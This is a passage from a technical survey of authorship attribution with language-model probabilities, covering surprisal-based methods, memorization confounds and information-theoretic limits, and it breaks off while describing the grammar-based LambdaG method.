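Huang and colleagues looked for the tokens behind a decision by colouring each token of a blog post by its surprisal, once under the true author's model and once under the runner-up's. The two pictures looked almost identical because both models had learned general English from the same base. The differences showed only when they subtracted one surprisal from the other. The word "refuses" was much more likely under the true author's model, while "crappy" was more likely under the runner-up's.

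Many tokens did almost nothing to distinguish the candidates. Every author's model gave "to" a high probability after "refuses". When the blogger wrote "DON'T" in capitals, the models gave different probabilities to "DON", but all gave a high probability to the final "T" after it. The same word could matter in one place and not in another. The first "I" in the post was about equally probable under all 50 candidates' models, whereas two later ones counted against the true author. A table of word frequencies would have combined all three into one number.

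With more than two candidates, Huang and colleagues subtract the average surprisal under all the other models:

L_A(xᵢ) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ L_j(xᵢ), summed over j ≠ A

Negative values favour A. Adding these values over the whole document ranks the candidates in the same order as perplexity, because the total surprisal under all K models is the same for every candidate. For a single token, though, comparing with the average can mislead. The word "bored" favoured the true author over the average of the other 49 candidates, but favoured the runner-up over the true author. An expert who has to explain an attribution should therefore also show the comparison with the closest rival, since the posterior odds usually depend mostly on it.

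### Content words and topic

The tokens that gave the strongest evidence were often content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, whereas most investigators since Mosteller and Wallace have preferred function words. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their tests using the surprisals of one word class at a time. Of the 20 classes, punctuation gave the highest accuracy and nouns the second highest. Verbs, proper nouns and adjectives were also in the top seven. No single class did as well as all the tokens together.

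Huang and colleagues conclude that a content word carries more information about the author, on average, than a function word, because, they say, a writer can choose among many nouns at a given point but often has only one possible preposition. This is plausible, but the test does not establish it. The accuracy of a word class depended almost entirely on how common the class was, with a rank correlation above 0.95 in every collection. Huang and colleagues reply that they had divided each total by the number of tokens in the class. However, that number is the same for every candidate, so dividing by it cannot change which candidate comes first, and a common class still has the advantage of more evidence.

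Suppose a document has 100 nouns with an average margin of 0.02 bits and 25 determiners (words like "the" and "this") with an average margin of 0.03 bits, and the margins vary equally from token to token in both classes. A determiner then carries one and a half times as much evidence as a noun. But the nouns would still identify the author more reliably, because chance variation evens out better over 100 tokens than over 25. A fair comparison of the two classes would use the same number of tokens from each.

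Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, came closer to such a test. They trained language models to identify who wrote single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels, then hid either all the stop words (very common words, mostly function words) or the same number of randomly chosen words. On novels left out of this training, hiding random words reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points more than hiding stop words for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and by about half a point more for Flan-T5 XL. Stop words were therefore no more useful than the average word. Llama's larger difference may partly reflect memory, because its earlier training evidently included many of the novels.

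Content words also depend on a text's topic, but Huang and colleagues argue in their 2024 preprint that they can still help identify the writer. Their example is "baseball", which is weak evidence of who wrote a text about baseball, but in a text about something else may point to a writer who likes baseball metaphors. In one blog post, the attribution depended largely on the word "towns". The post was about a new restaurant in one town, and its author used "towns" for comic effect to mean the people of other towns.

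A model of a sports blogger assigns a higher probability to the first mention of "baseball" in an article than a model of a cook does, even if the cook wrote the article. Later mentions are easier for both models to predict because the earlier text is in their context.

The film reviews provide some evidence that the method does not depend on topic alone. Accuracy was highest on them, even though all the texts are about films and a reviewer rarely reviews the same film twice. Topic could still help identify a reviewer who prefers horror films or musicals. In the 2025 tests, Huang and colleagues also removed character names and other obvious signs of topic, but they did not test authors on new topics. Tyo and colleagues ran that test with the older methods. On the Guardian articles, the n-gram classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 87 when the questioned texts had a new topic or came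 from a new genre, and PPM's fell from 86 to 69 with a new topic. GPT-2's 94.5 per cent comes from the easier random division.

### One known text in the prompt

An investigator may have only one known text by each candidate, which is very little for further training. Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, therefore used prompting. Their prompt consists of the candidate's known text, the line "Here is the text from the same author:" and the questioned document. The model, usually Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, gives a probability to every token of the questioned document. They repeat this with each candidate's text and, with equal priors, compute the posterior

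P(A | x) = 2^(−L_A(x)) / Σ 2^(−L_j(x))

where the sum covers all the candidates.

The order of the texts matters. If the investigator put the questioned document first and scored each candidate's known text after it, the entropies of those texts would not cancel, and a candidate with predictable prose would have an advantage.

Hu and colleagues derive the method from two assumptions. The first is that an author's texts are independent of one another once the author is known. The second is that the known text is enough to identify its author beyond doubt, so that the probability of x after A's text equals its probability under A's true distribution. A single film review can hardly satisfy the second assumption, but the ranking doesn't need it, because the same rule follows from the minimum description length comparison without it.

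In an example from Hu and colleagues, a film review has a natural log probability of −958.41 after one reviewer's text and −964.51 after another's. The difference of 6.1 nats, or 8.8 bits, gives odds of about 450 to 1 in favour of the first reviewer. This difference is less than 1 per cent of the review's total surprisal, or about 0.025 bits for each of its roughly 350 words and punctuation marks. Hu and colleagues measured how often the ranking was right, but they did not test whether odds of this size can be trusted.

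Each test used ten authors drawn at random, one known text by each, and one questioned text by one of the ten. Over 100 tests, Llama 3 70B identified the author of 85 per cent of the film reviews and 82 per cent of the blog posts, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. The paper presents these results as new baselines for attribution from one text per candidate. With 50 reviewers, accuracy was 76 per cent. The GPT-2 models reached 99.5 per cent with 62 reviewers, although Llama 3 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters, but they had about 800 known reviews per author, while Llama had one.

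Without the introductory line, accuracy on the film reviews fell to 70 per cent, probably because the prompt then gave less indication that the second review was by the same person. Three longer instructions to attend to writing style or grammar gave accuracies of 83 to 87 per cent, which were not clearly better than the short line's.

Hu and colleagues also compared base models with versions that their developer had trained further for dialogue.

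| Model | Film reviews, base | Film reviews, dialogue | Blogs, base | Blogs, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 68% | 79% | 69% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 69% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 79% | 82% | 79% |

Each figure has a standard error of three to five points, so the differences between the two 70B base models could be due to chance. But the dialogue version did worse in all eight comparisons. Training for dialogue teaches a model to predict the answers of a helpful assistant, which probably makes it worse at predicting what reviewers and bloggers write. Versions of Llama 2 trained on computer code also did worse, at 70 to 78 per cent.

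The same study shows that a model's probabilities can contain information that its answers do not. When Hu and colleagues gave the dialogue version of Llama 3 70B all ten known texts and asked it who wrote the questioned one, it was right for 31 per cent of the film reviews and 22 per cent of the blog posts. When they used its probabilities instead, they identified the right writer for 79 per cent of each. GPT-4 Turbo, which they could only ask for an answer, was right for 34 per cent of the reviews and 62 per cent of the posts.

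### Could the base model have seen the test texts?

The reviews, blogs and news articles in these tests had long been public, and the base models learned from text on the internet. A model that has seen a document may predict it from memory. Huang and colleagues argue that this is irrelevant to their results. They say that WebText, the training data of GPT-2, consists of Reddit posts and linked pages with at least three upvotes, and does not appear to include their collections. They add that even if it did, memorization would affect all the author models equally, because they come from the same base model.

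The first argument is weaker for the Guardian collection than for the others, because newspaper articles are just the kind of page that people link to on Reddit. The second is partly right. Let L₀ be the code length of the questioned document under the base model, and let G_A be the number of bits that A's known writings save. Then L_A = L₀ − G_A, and

L_B − L_A = G_A − G_B

L₀ cancels, so memorization that shortens the code for every candidate by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison. But the savings can depend on what the base model has memorized. The invented figures below, in bits, show two ways this can happen.

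| Questioned document | Base model | A's model | B's model | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 1,000 | 960 | 980 | 20 |
| Known by heart | 50 | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| Remembered together with A's other texts | 900 | 600 | 880 | 280 |

If the base model has memorized the document, A's writings can hardly improve the prediction. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of only 0.014 bits, and no author model can reduce it by more than that. Most of the evidence of authorship is lost, and the reported accuracy will be too low.

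In the last row, the base model was trained on the document alongside A's other writings, for instance on a page that collects one user's reviews. Training further on A's texts, or including one in the prompt, may then raise the document's probability because the model memorized them together, while B's texts have no such effect. Reported accuracy will then be too high, and the advantage will disappear for a private letter that no model was trained on. Prompting seems especially vulnerable to this, because it directly measures how probable one text is after another. Hu and colleagues report no check for it.

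The comparison can also be uneven if the base model has memorized some candidates' known writings. If it already predicts candidate A's known texts almost perfectly, further training on them changes it little, while training on candidate B's unfamiliar texts produces a model that differs much more from the base.

In Hicke and Mimno's tests, such memory was uneven across authors. Before any further training, they asked Llama 3 8B who wrote sentences taken from 81 novels by 27 writers. It was right for 33 per cent of the sentences overall, 88 per cent of those by Charles Dickens and 1.3 per cent of those by Marie Corelli. It did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. After they trained the model to name all 27 authors, its accuracy fell to 44 per cent for Dickens and rose to 62 per cent for Corelli. They suggest that the training overwrote some of what the model had memorised. Because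 this was a single model trained to output names, the result is only indirect evidence about a set of author models, but it counts against the assumption that further training leaves a base model's memory unchanged. The risk also depends heavily on the base model, since Flan-T5 XL attributed only one sentence correctly before training.

Asking a model who wrote a text is an imperfect test of whether the text was in its training data. *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages* (2025) gave two language models 1,000-character excerpts from Greek books. For some authors, including Aeschylus, a model was right every time it gave that author's name, which the study treats as a sign of earlier exposure. For five others, one model never gave the right name, and the study considers leakage unlikely. But a single lucky guess would also count as a perfect record. A text may also have been in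 the training data without its author's name, in which case the model could still predict the words from memory.

Models trained from scratch, like those Stropkay and colleagues made for the eight novelists, avoid the problem but need a large body of work from each candidate. For a pretrained model, an investigator could test the method on texts by the same authors from before and after the model's training data was collected, matched for topic and length. If the method were clearly more accurate on the older texts, memorization would be a likely reason.

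## Must a better text model identify authors better?

A fall in the author models' average surprisal does not always make attribution more accurate. It seems natural to expect that it would, because developers keep producing language models that predict text better, and most recent author models start from one of them. Attribution is provably as accurate as any method can make it when the author models reach the writers' true distributions.

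Some evidence makes the strong form look plausible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits per character to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers had higher average scores, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and score. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, and none of the benchmarks tested whether a model could identify who wrote a text.

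### What holds in the limit

Let P(a) be the prior probability that author a wrote the questioned document, P(x | a) the true distribution of that author's texts, and Q(x | a) the author model. Suppose for now that the investigator uses the right prior. We can factor the joint probability of an author and a text in two ways, starting with either the author or the text:

P(a) P(x | a) = P(x) P(a | x)

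P(a) Q(x | a) = Q(x) Q(a | x)

Here P(x) is the true probability of the text when we don't know which candidate is writing. Q(x) is the mixture of the author models, weighted by the prior, and Q(a | x) is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives the investigator. If we divide the first line by the second, P(a) cancels. Taking logarithms and averaging over all authors and their texts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

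Σ P(a) D(P(x | a)‖Q(x | a)) = D(P(x)‖Q(x)) + Σ P(x) D(P(a | x)‖Q(a | x))

The left side is the author models' excess loss, in bits per document, over the authors' own entropies. The first term on the right is the excess loss of the mixture as a model of text by an unnamed candidate. The second term, the attribution excess, measures how far the investigator's posterior probabilities are from the best ones anyone could calculate from the text, also in bits per document.

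Neither term on the right can be negative, so the attribution excess is never larger than the excess loss of the author models. If better training reduces their excess loss to zero, the attribution excess also goes to zero. The investigator then has the true posterior probabilities, and choosing the most likely author gives the lowest possible error rate.

Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, turns this into a statement about errors. If the attribution excess is ε bits per document, the error rate is above the lowest possible rate by at most

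√(2 ln 2 · ε)

An excess of 0.0001 bits per document therefore lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and an excess of 0.01 bits lowers it by at most 12 points.

A wrong prior over the candidates adds the term D(P(a)‖Q(a)) to the left side of the theorem. If the investigator treats two candidates as equally plausible when the true odds are 9 to 1, the term is 0.53 bits per document, regardless of the document's length. If the true author is missing from the list of candidates, the term is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

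### A better text model that attributes at chance

We can see why the strong form fails by giving writers A and B a second choice, whether to put a comma before each connective. Both use a comma nine times out of ten, whichever connective follows. This choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so each writer's entropy rises from 1.50 to 1.97 bits per connective.

One investigator's two models have the right proportions of "and", "but" and "while" for each writer, but both give the comma a probability of 1/2. The comma then takes 1 bit instead of 0.47, for a total of 2.50 bits per connective. A second investigator has the right probability for the comma but has pooled the two writers' connectives, so both models use the proportions 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The connectives then take 1.56 bits, and the total is 2.03.

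The second pair is the better model of text, needing about 122 bits for 60 connectives, compared with 150 for the first pair. But its two models are identical, so every text has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the investigator has to guess. In the first pair, both models make the same mistake about commas, so it cancels and the likelihood ratio is exactly what the true distributions would give. The error rate is about 1.1 per cent after 60 connectives.

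The chain rule shows where each pair's excess bits belong. All columns of the table except the last show this for a document with a single connective.

| | Bits per connective | Excess loss of author models | Excess loss of mixture | Attribution excess | Error rate after 60 connectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right connectives, wrong comma | 2.50 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Pooled connectives, right comma | 2.03 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.061 | 50% |

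All of the first pair's excess comes from misjudging something the writers have in common. The second pair's excess is small, but it comes entirely from misjudging how they differ. Replacing the first pair with the second would reduce the excess by 0.47 bits per connective, but the investigator would lose all ability to attribute texts.

The comma stands for everything the candidates share, such as spelling, grammar and common knowledge. A language model that improves only in these respects lowers every candidate's code length by about the same amount, so the comparison between candidates hardly changes. An investigator who has little writing by each candidate can do something similar to pooling by keeping the author models close to general English. This may lower the models' loss on new texts, but too much of it removes the differences between the candidates.

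By the chain rule, a lower loss is guaranteed to reduce the attribution excess if the new author models' total excess loss is smaller than the old models' attribution excess. This condition is very hard to meet in practice.

### Fifty bits of slack

Suppose there are 50 equally plausible candidates, and the author models have an excess loss of 0.1 bits per token, or 50 bits over a 500-token document. Naming one of 50 authors takes 5.6 bits, so an investigator who ignores the document and gives each candidate a probability of 2 per cent has an attribution excess of at most 5.6 bits. The theorem allows the author models an attribution excess of up to 50 bits, so it can't rule out that they are useless. To rule this out, their excess loss over the document would have to be below 5.6 bits, or about 0.011 bits per token, and lower still if the document doesn't fully identify its author.

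Nobody can measure the excess loss of a model of human writing, because the writer's entropy is unknown. But the gap between two models' losses is a minimum for the worse model's excess. In Delétang and colleagues' test on Wikipedia, Chinchilla 70B used about 0.05 fewer bits per character than Llama 2 7B, or roughly 100 fewer bits over a 2,000-character document. Llama 2's excess on such text is therefore at least that large, unless Chinchilla's lead came from memorised pages.

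A gap too small to matter for compression can still be large for attribution. The theorem of Mazor and colleagues allows a predictor and the matching compressor to differ by 2 bits, which is trivial when storing a book but twice the 1 bit needed to name one of two equally plausible authors.

Experiments in image recognition provide evidence of the same problem. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained models that give an image a probability under each of ten classes, and then classified images by Bayes' rule. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one version only for high likelihood. Another had an extra term in its training objective that rewarded correct classification, and a third used a different design for the part of the model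 that represents the class.

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per value | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Extra reward for classification | 83.2% | 3.54 | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| New design | 84.0% | 3.53 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

On both collections, the version with the best likelihood was the worst classifier. A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values and takes more than 10,000 bits to encode. A model that ignores the classes loses at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image, so training for likelihood does little to make it learn them. The extra reward for classification made the photograph model about 200 bits worse per image but raised its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

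Fetaya and colleagues also found that pairing an image with the wrong class does not give it a noticeably low likelihood. A lead of about 20 bits over each of nine rivals is enough to make a class 99.999 per cent certain, but likelihoods vary by far more than that from image to image. This is another reason a single likelihood can't show who wrote a text.

*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) reports a related result for images from 1,000 classes. Giving the model the class, which is worth at most 10 bits per image, changed the likelihood little, but the generated images looked much better. A feature can thus be obvious to a viewer and barely affect the loss.

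The problem was known long before neural image models. In *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) classified data with Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another. They used a program to choose the network with the best minimum description length score. On 25 data sets, these networks did better than naive Bayes on some and worse on others, even though naive Bayes crudely assumes that all attributes are independent within a class.

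Friedman and colleagues explain the failures by splitting the log-likelihood into two parts, one for the probability of the class given the attributes and one for the probability of the attributes themselves. Only the first part affects classification, but with many attributes the second is far larger. To fix this, they made every attribute depend directly on the class, while still allowing some dependence between attributes. Separate author models have a similar structure, because every token's probability can differ between candidates. But this structure can't distinguish candidates whose fitted probabilities are the same, as happens with the pooled models of A and B.

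Likelihood and accuracy don't always conflict. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) describes a trade-off between them in earlier work but reports a model with better likelihood and accuracy than other generative classifiers on CIFAR-10. Better likelihood still did not always bring better accuracy, since a deeper version of the model had a slightly worse likelihood and the same accuracy.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

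The likelihood rule is a generative classifier, which models each author's texts and then uses Bayes' rule to identify the author. A discriminative classifier models P(a | x) directly, without assigning the text a probability. In terms of the chain rule, it is trained to reduce only the attribution excess. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised solving the classification problem directly and never solving "a more general problem as an intermediate step".

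Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested this advice by comparing two methods that use the same kind of formula. For two candidates, the formula for the log odds is

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are features of the text, such as how often each word occurs. Naive Bayes, the generative method, calculates each weight from how common the feature is in each candidate's writing. In the toy example without commas, the weights are +1 for "and", 0 for "but" and −1 for "while", in bits. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, instead adjusts all the weights together until the formula fits the known authors of the training texts.

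Naive Bayes and logistic regression weight features differently when the features depend on one another. Suppose the words "vice" and "versa" occur only together, and A uses the phrase twice as often as B. Naive Bayes counts 1 bit of evidence for each word, although the phrase provides only 1 bit in total. Logistic regression can give each word half the weight.

With unlimited training examples, the discriminative method therefore has an error rate at least as low as the generative one. But Ng and Jordan show that naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to approach its own limiting error rate. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features n for logistic regression, but may grow only in proportion to log n for naive Bayes. Going from a thousand features to a million would then double the number of examples needed for naive Bayes and multiply it by about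 a thousand for logistic regression.

The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each feature's probability separately. The chance that one estimate is wrong by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples are enough to make all the estimates in a much larger set accurate. Accurate estimates produce good decisions only if the total evidence is seldom close to zero. That is plausible when a fixed share of the features differ between the classes, because the expected total then grows in proportion to n.

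Ng and Jordan compared the two methods on 15 public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random training-test splits. The results largely matched the theory: naive Bayes tended to do better with few examples and logistic regression with many. Logistic regression never caught up on a few data sets, most of which were too small to show its later advantage. Their formal analysis of the discriminative method assumes that it minimises the number of training errors, which is hard to do in practice. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the analysis to the loss that logistic regression normally minimises, and again finds that the required number of examples is proportional to n.

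The number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This could help in authorship cases, which often have thousands of features and few known documents, but generative models in general don't share the advantage. Ng and Jordan point out that an earlier comparison by Bradley Efron used a generative model that also estimated how every pair of features varies together. Such a model needs at least about as many examples as features, so it can't learn much faster than logistic regression. A neural author model with 124 million parameters differs even more from naive Bayes.

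The attribution experiments do not settle the question either. In Huang, Murakami and Grieve's tests, the discriminative n-gram classifier did at least as well as the generative PPM program on all four collections, but the two methods also used different features.

An investigator can combine generative and discriminative approaches. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) does this by linking naive Bayes to logistic regression. Forensic calibration is a simple case, because it corrects the output of generative models with a discriminative step.

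### The gain from knowing the author

What has to improve is the amount by which knowing the author helps to predict the text. For a set of author models, we can define this gain as the average of

log₂ [Q(x | a) / Q(x)] = log₂ [Q(a | x) / P(a)]

over authors and their texts. The left side is the number of bits saved when the sender switches from the mixture to the right author's model. The right side is the number of bits by which reading the text raises the true author's log probability. The two are equal by Bayes' rule.

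For the true distributions, the gain is the mutual information between author and text, I(author; text). Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe mutual information as the change in uncertainty about one variable when we learn another. Here it equals the entropy of the author before reading the text minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. It depends on how the candidates write and how long the document is, not on any model.

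No set of author models can have a higher gain than this. David Barber and Felix Agakov published the general result in 2003, and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the exact size of the gap. In our notation,

gain = I(author; text) − Σ P(x) D(P(a | x)‖Q(a | x))

The subtracted term is the attribution excess. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves, using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, that the gain reaches the ceiling only if the model's posterior is the true one. The repaired claim is therefore exact, because a change to the author models that raises the gain brings the posterior probabilities closer to the true ones by the same number of bits.

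We can check this on a single connective by A. "And" raises A's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. "While" lowers it to 1/3, a loss of 0.585 bits, and "but" leaves it unchanged. The average gain is 1/2 × 0.415 − 1/4 × 0.585, or 0.061 bits, which is the mutual information. The models with the wrong comma reach this maximum, and the pooled models gain nothing. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a closely related measure can also be negative for an individual case when its average is positive.

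The gain, unlike the excess loss, can be measured without knowing the writers' entropy. An investigator can take new documents of known authorship, calculate the posterior probability of each true author, and average the base-2 logarithms. If 50 candidates are equally likely beforehand, the gain is 5.6 bits plus that average, which is zero or negative. Apart from chance variation in the test documents, the gain is a lower bound on the information the texts contain about their author.

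The comparison must use the mixture of the same author models, not a separate model of general text. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) warns that a difference between two separately estimated cross-entropies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose A's and B's models are perfect, with a cross-entropy of 1.97 bits per connective, while the separate model pools the connectives and gets the comma wrong, with a cross-entropy of 2.56 bits. The difference is 0.59 bits, almost ten times the information that a connective contains about its author. If instead the author models get the comma wrong and the separate model gets it right, the cross-entropies are 2.50 and 2.03 bits. The difference is then −0.47 bits, although the author models still attribute texts well.

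In a long document, comparing author models with a single pooled model can also overstate how much information the author's name gives. Perfect author models save 0.061 bits per connective compared with a model that always uses the pooled proportions, or 3.7 bits over 60 connectives, but the name of one of two authors gives at most 1 bit. The mixture avoids this error because its weights move towards the right author as the text continues, so knowing the name helps less and less. For a pretrained model, the saving from further training on A's writings is also a poor measure of what the model has learned about A, because much of the saving may come from learning how blogs or film reviews are written in general.

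A higher gain means better probabilities, but it doesn't always mean a more accurate choice of author. Suppose A's model gives "and", "but" and "while" probabilities of 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12, and B's model swaps the first and last. Each "and" then counts as 3 bits for A instead of 1, and each "while" as 3 bits for B. These models choose the same author as the true distributions for every text. But the probabilities they give for each author are far too extreme, so their gain on a single connective is −0.13 bits. Dividing every log-likelihood ratio by three would calibrate these probabilities without changing any choice.

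Mutual information is also a ceiling for an investigator with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the original text but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. They therefore define usable information for a limited family of models V. Applied to attribution, it is

I_V(text → author) = H_V(author) − H_V(author | text)

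where each H_V is the lowest average surprisal that any model in V can reach when predicting the author, first without the text and then with it. If V includes every possible model, this equals the mutual information. Processing a text can't add to the mutual information, but it can add to the usable information, as decryption does. In the same way, a neural network may extract evidence that is present in the text but that a table of letter pairs misses.

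This gives some support to the hope that stronger models help. Enlarging V keeps every model in the old family available, so H_V(author | text) cannot rise. The usable information then cannot fall either, provided that the old family could already give each candidate the right prior probability, because H_V(author) was then as low as it can be. But that guarantee applies to the model in V that best predicts the author, and ordinary training optimizes prediction of the text. If V contained only the two pairs of models for A and B, the pair with the wrong comma would best predict the author, and the pooled pair would best predict the text. Choosing a model by how well it attributes texts requires documents with known authors, and Xu and colleagues warn that a complex family can overfit when there are few of them.

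## Do better models identify authors better in experiments?

A direct test would measure how well several language models from one family predict a set of new texts, and how often each model identifies the texts' authors. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Pablo Miralles-González and colleagues come close to this by varying model size. Accuracy rose with size on fiction but not on emails. But size is only a rough guide to how well a model predicts text. A much cruder method that looks only at grammar can also identify authors well.

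### Scoring a text against a neutral rewrite

Miralles-González and colleagues measure how much a sample of an author's style helps a model to restore a text from a plain version of it. First, a model with 12 billion parameters rewrites both the known text a and the questioned text x in a style as dry and simple as possible. The scoring model then reads the neutral version of a, the original a, and the neutral version of x, and gives a probability to each token of the original x. If N(a) and N(x) are the neutral versions and x has n tokens, the score is

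(1/n) log₂ Q(x | N(a), a, N(x))

This extends the prompting method of Hu and colleagues, which did not use neutral versions. The neutral version N(x) already gives the model the subject matter of the questioned text x. If x is a story about a dragon, the model can predict the word "dragon" from N(x), so a known text about dragons helps it predict x little more than one about ships does.

Miralles-González and colleagues also tried verification without the neutral versions. Performance dropped sharply where topic was a poor clue to authorship, but changed little and sometimes improved where topic was a good one. The rewrite does not have to be neutral. An ordinary paraphrase worked about as well for verification, and in one attribution test a rewrite in the style of Shakespeare raised accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent.

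To attribute a text, they average the scores from each candidate's known texts and choose the candidate with the highest average. The questioned text's difficulty cancels in this comparison, but verification needs one threshold that works for all texts, including unpredictable ones. The simpler of their two solutions subtracts the score that the model gives without a known text:

(1/n) log₂ [Q(x | N(a), a, N(x)) / Q(x | N(x))]

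This normalised score is the number of bits per token that the known text saves when predicting the questioned text. It resembles the gain from knowing the author, but it is pointwise, meaning that it applies to a single pair of texts, and it uses a sample of writing in place of the author's name. The score is positive if the sample makes the questioned text easier to predict and negative if it makes it harder. It is calculated with each text in turn as the sample, and the two results are averaged.

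A sample from any writer can save some bits, because it also shows the model what the task is and what this kind of text looks like. Most of that help comes at the start of a text. In the tests on Reddit comments, the saving was largest for the first few tokens and then settled at a lower level, so short texts tend to score higher whoever wrote them.

The second solution therefore also scores the questioned text using other texts from the same kind of source as the sample. It subtracts the highest of these comparison scores from the score obtained with the known text. Suppose a questioned text of 100 tokens takes 300 bits with no sample, 270 bits after the suspected author's sample and 285 bits after the most helpful comparison text. The first solution gives a score of 0.30 bits per token. The second gives 0.15, because somebody else's writing produces half of the saving. The comparison texts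 in the experiments came from the same collections as the test texts, and Miralles-González and colleagues acknowledge that a real investigator may not have texts that match so well.

### Accuracy by model size

The attribution tests used four open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama family. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote all the neutral versions, so only the scoring model changed. The last column shows the best result from existing models that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its style.

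| Collection | Candidates | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Best style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN11, emails | 26 or 72 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 19.8% |
| PAN12, fiction | 3 to 14 | 33.3% | 60.7% | 44.1% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| PAN18, English fan fiction | 5 to 20 | 46.4% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| PAN19, English fan fiction | 9 | 70.0% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% | 76.1% |

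On all three fiction collections, the larger model in each family was at least 14 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one. PAN12 has at most 71 questioned texts, so its accuracy figures have standard errors of about six points, but PAN19 is far larger and shows the same pattern. In French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, the larger Llama model was also 18 to 22 points more accurate than the smaller one.

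Model size made no useful difference on emails. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that the collection is too noisy, because it contains faulty messages and the number of candidates varies. Alternatively, many emails may be too short to contain much evidence about their author, and if the small model already uses most of that evidence, a larger one can improve little on it. Separate accuracies for long and short emails would help to decide between these explanations.

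They tested verification on 11 collections, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. The average F1 scores were as follows.

| Method | 1B | 8B | 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without comparison texts | 64.0 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| With ten comparison texts | 67.4 | 71.9 | 74.9 |

Attribution improved in 42 of the 44 steps from one model size to the next, counting each collection and both methods separately. But using comparison texts helped about as much as making the model eight times larger. The smallest model with them did almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter model without them.

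The improvement was smaller where topic was less useful for identifying the author. With comparison texts, increasing the model's size from 1 to 24 billion parameters raised F1 by about 11 points on the two fan fiction collections, but by about 6 on the two Reddit tests with the strictest control of topic. The Reddit texts are single paragraphs, so their length may also have limited the improvement.

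As in Hu and colleagues' tests, a model's probabilities were more useful than its answers. When Miralles-González and colleagues asked the Mistral model directly whether two texts had the same author, the better of two prompts gave an average F1 of only 57.3.

### Size is not the same as loss

Larger models did better, but these results do not show that lower loss was the reason. Larger models in a family usually predict text better, but the study does not give the models' losses on the test texts. The verification series also changes from Llama to Mistral at the last step, and the two families differ in more than size. Even with both models at 1 billion parameters, Llama was up to 11 points more accurate than Gemma on the English fiction. Only the steps from Gemma 1B to 4B and from Llama 1B to 8B stay within one family.

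Within a model family, a larger model may also be better at learning a style from one example, which the method depends on. As in the example of the comma, predicting the text better does not by itself increase the evidence about its author. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to report each model's accuracy along with its loss after the right author's sample and after the wrong authors' samples.

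Memorization is another possible explanation, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training data and fan fiction is freely available online.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that size matters less once models are fairly large. Moving up to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points for Llama 2 but made no clear difference for Llama 3.

### A model of grammar alone

Nini, Halvani and colleagues took almost the opposite approach with LambdaG, the verification method of *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*. It removes most of the topic information from the texts, then fits n-gram models, which are far weaker than a neural language model. The main idea, as one of its designers describes it in the notes *Grammar as a biometric for Authorship Verification* (2024), is that each person's grammar is unique. The theory is that people store frequent word sequences as ready-made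 units, which differ from person to person. For example, one academic may habitually write "it is known that" and another "it is well established that".

LambdaG replaces nouns, adjectives and other content words with their parts of speech, but keeps function words and punctuation. "The captain of the ship was angry" becomes roughly "the NOUN of the NOUN was ADJECTIVE". LambdaG then fits a model to the candidate's known writings, masked in this way. The model predicts each token from up to nine preceding tokens in the same sentence.

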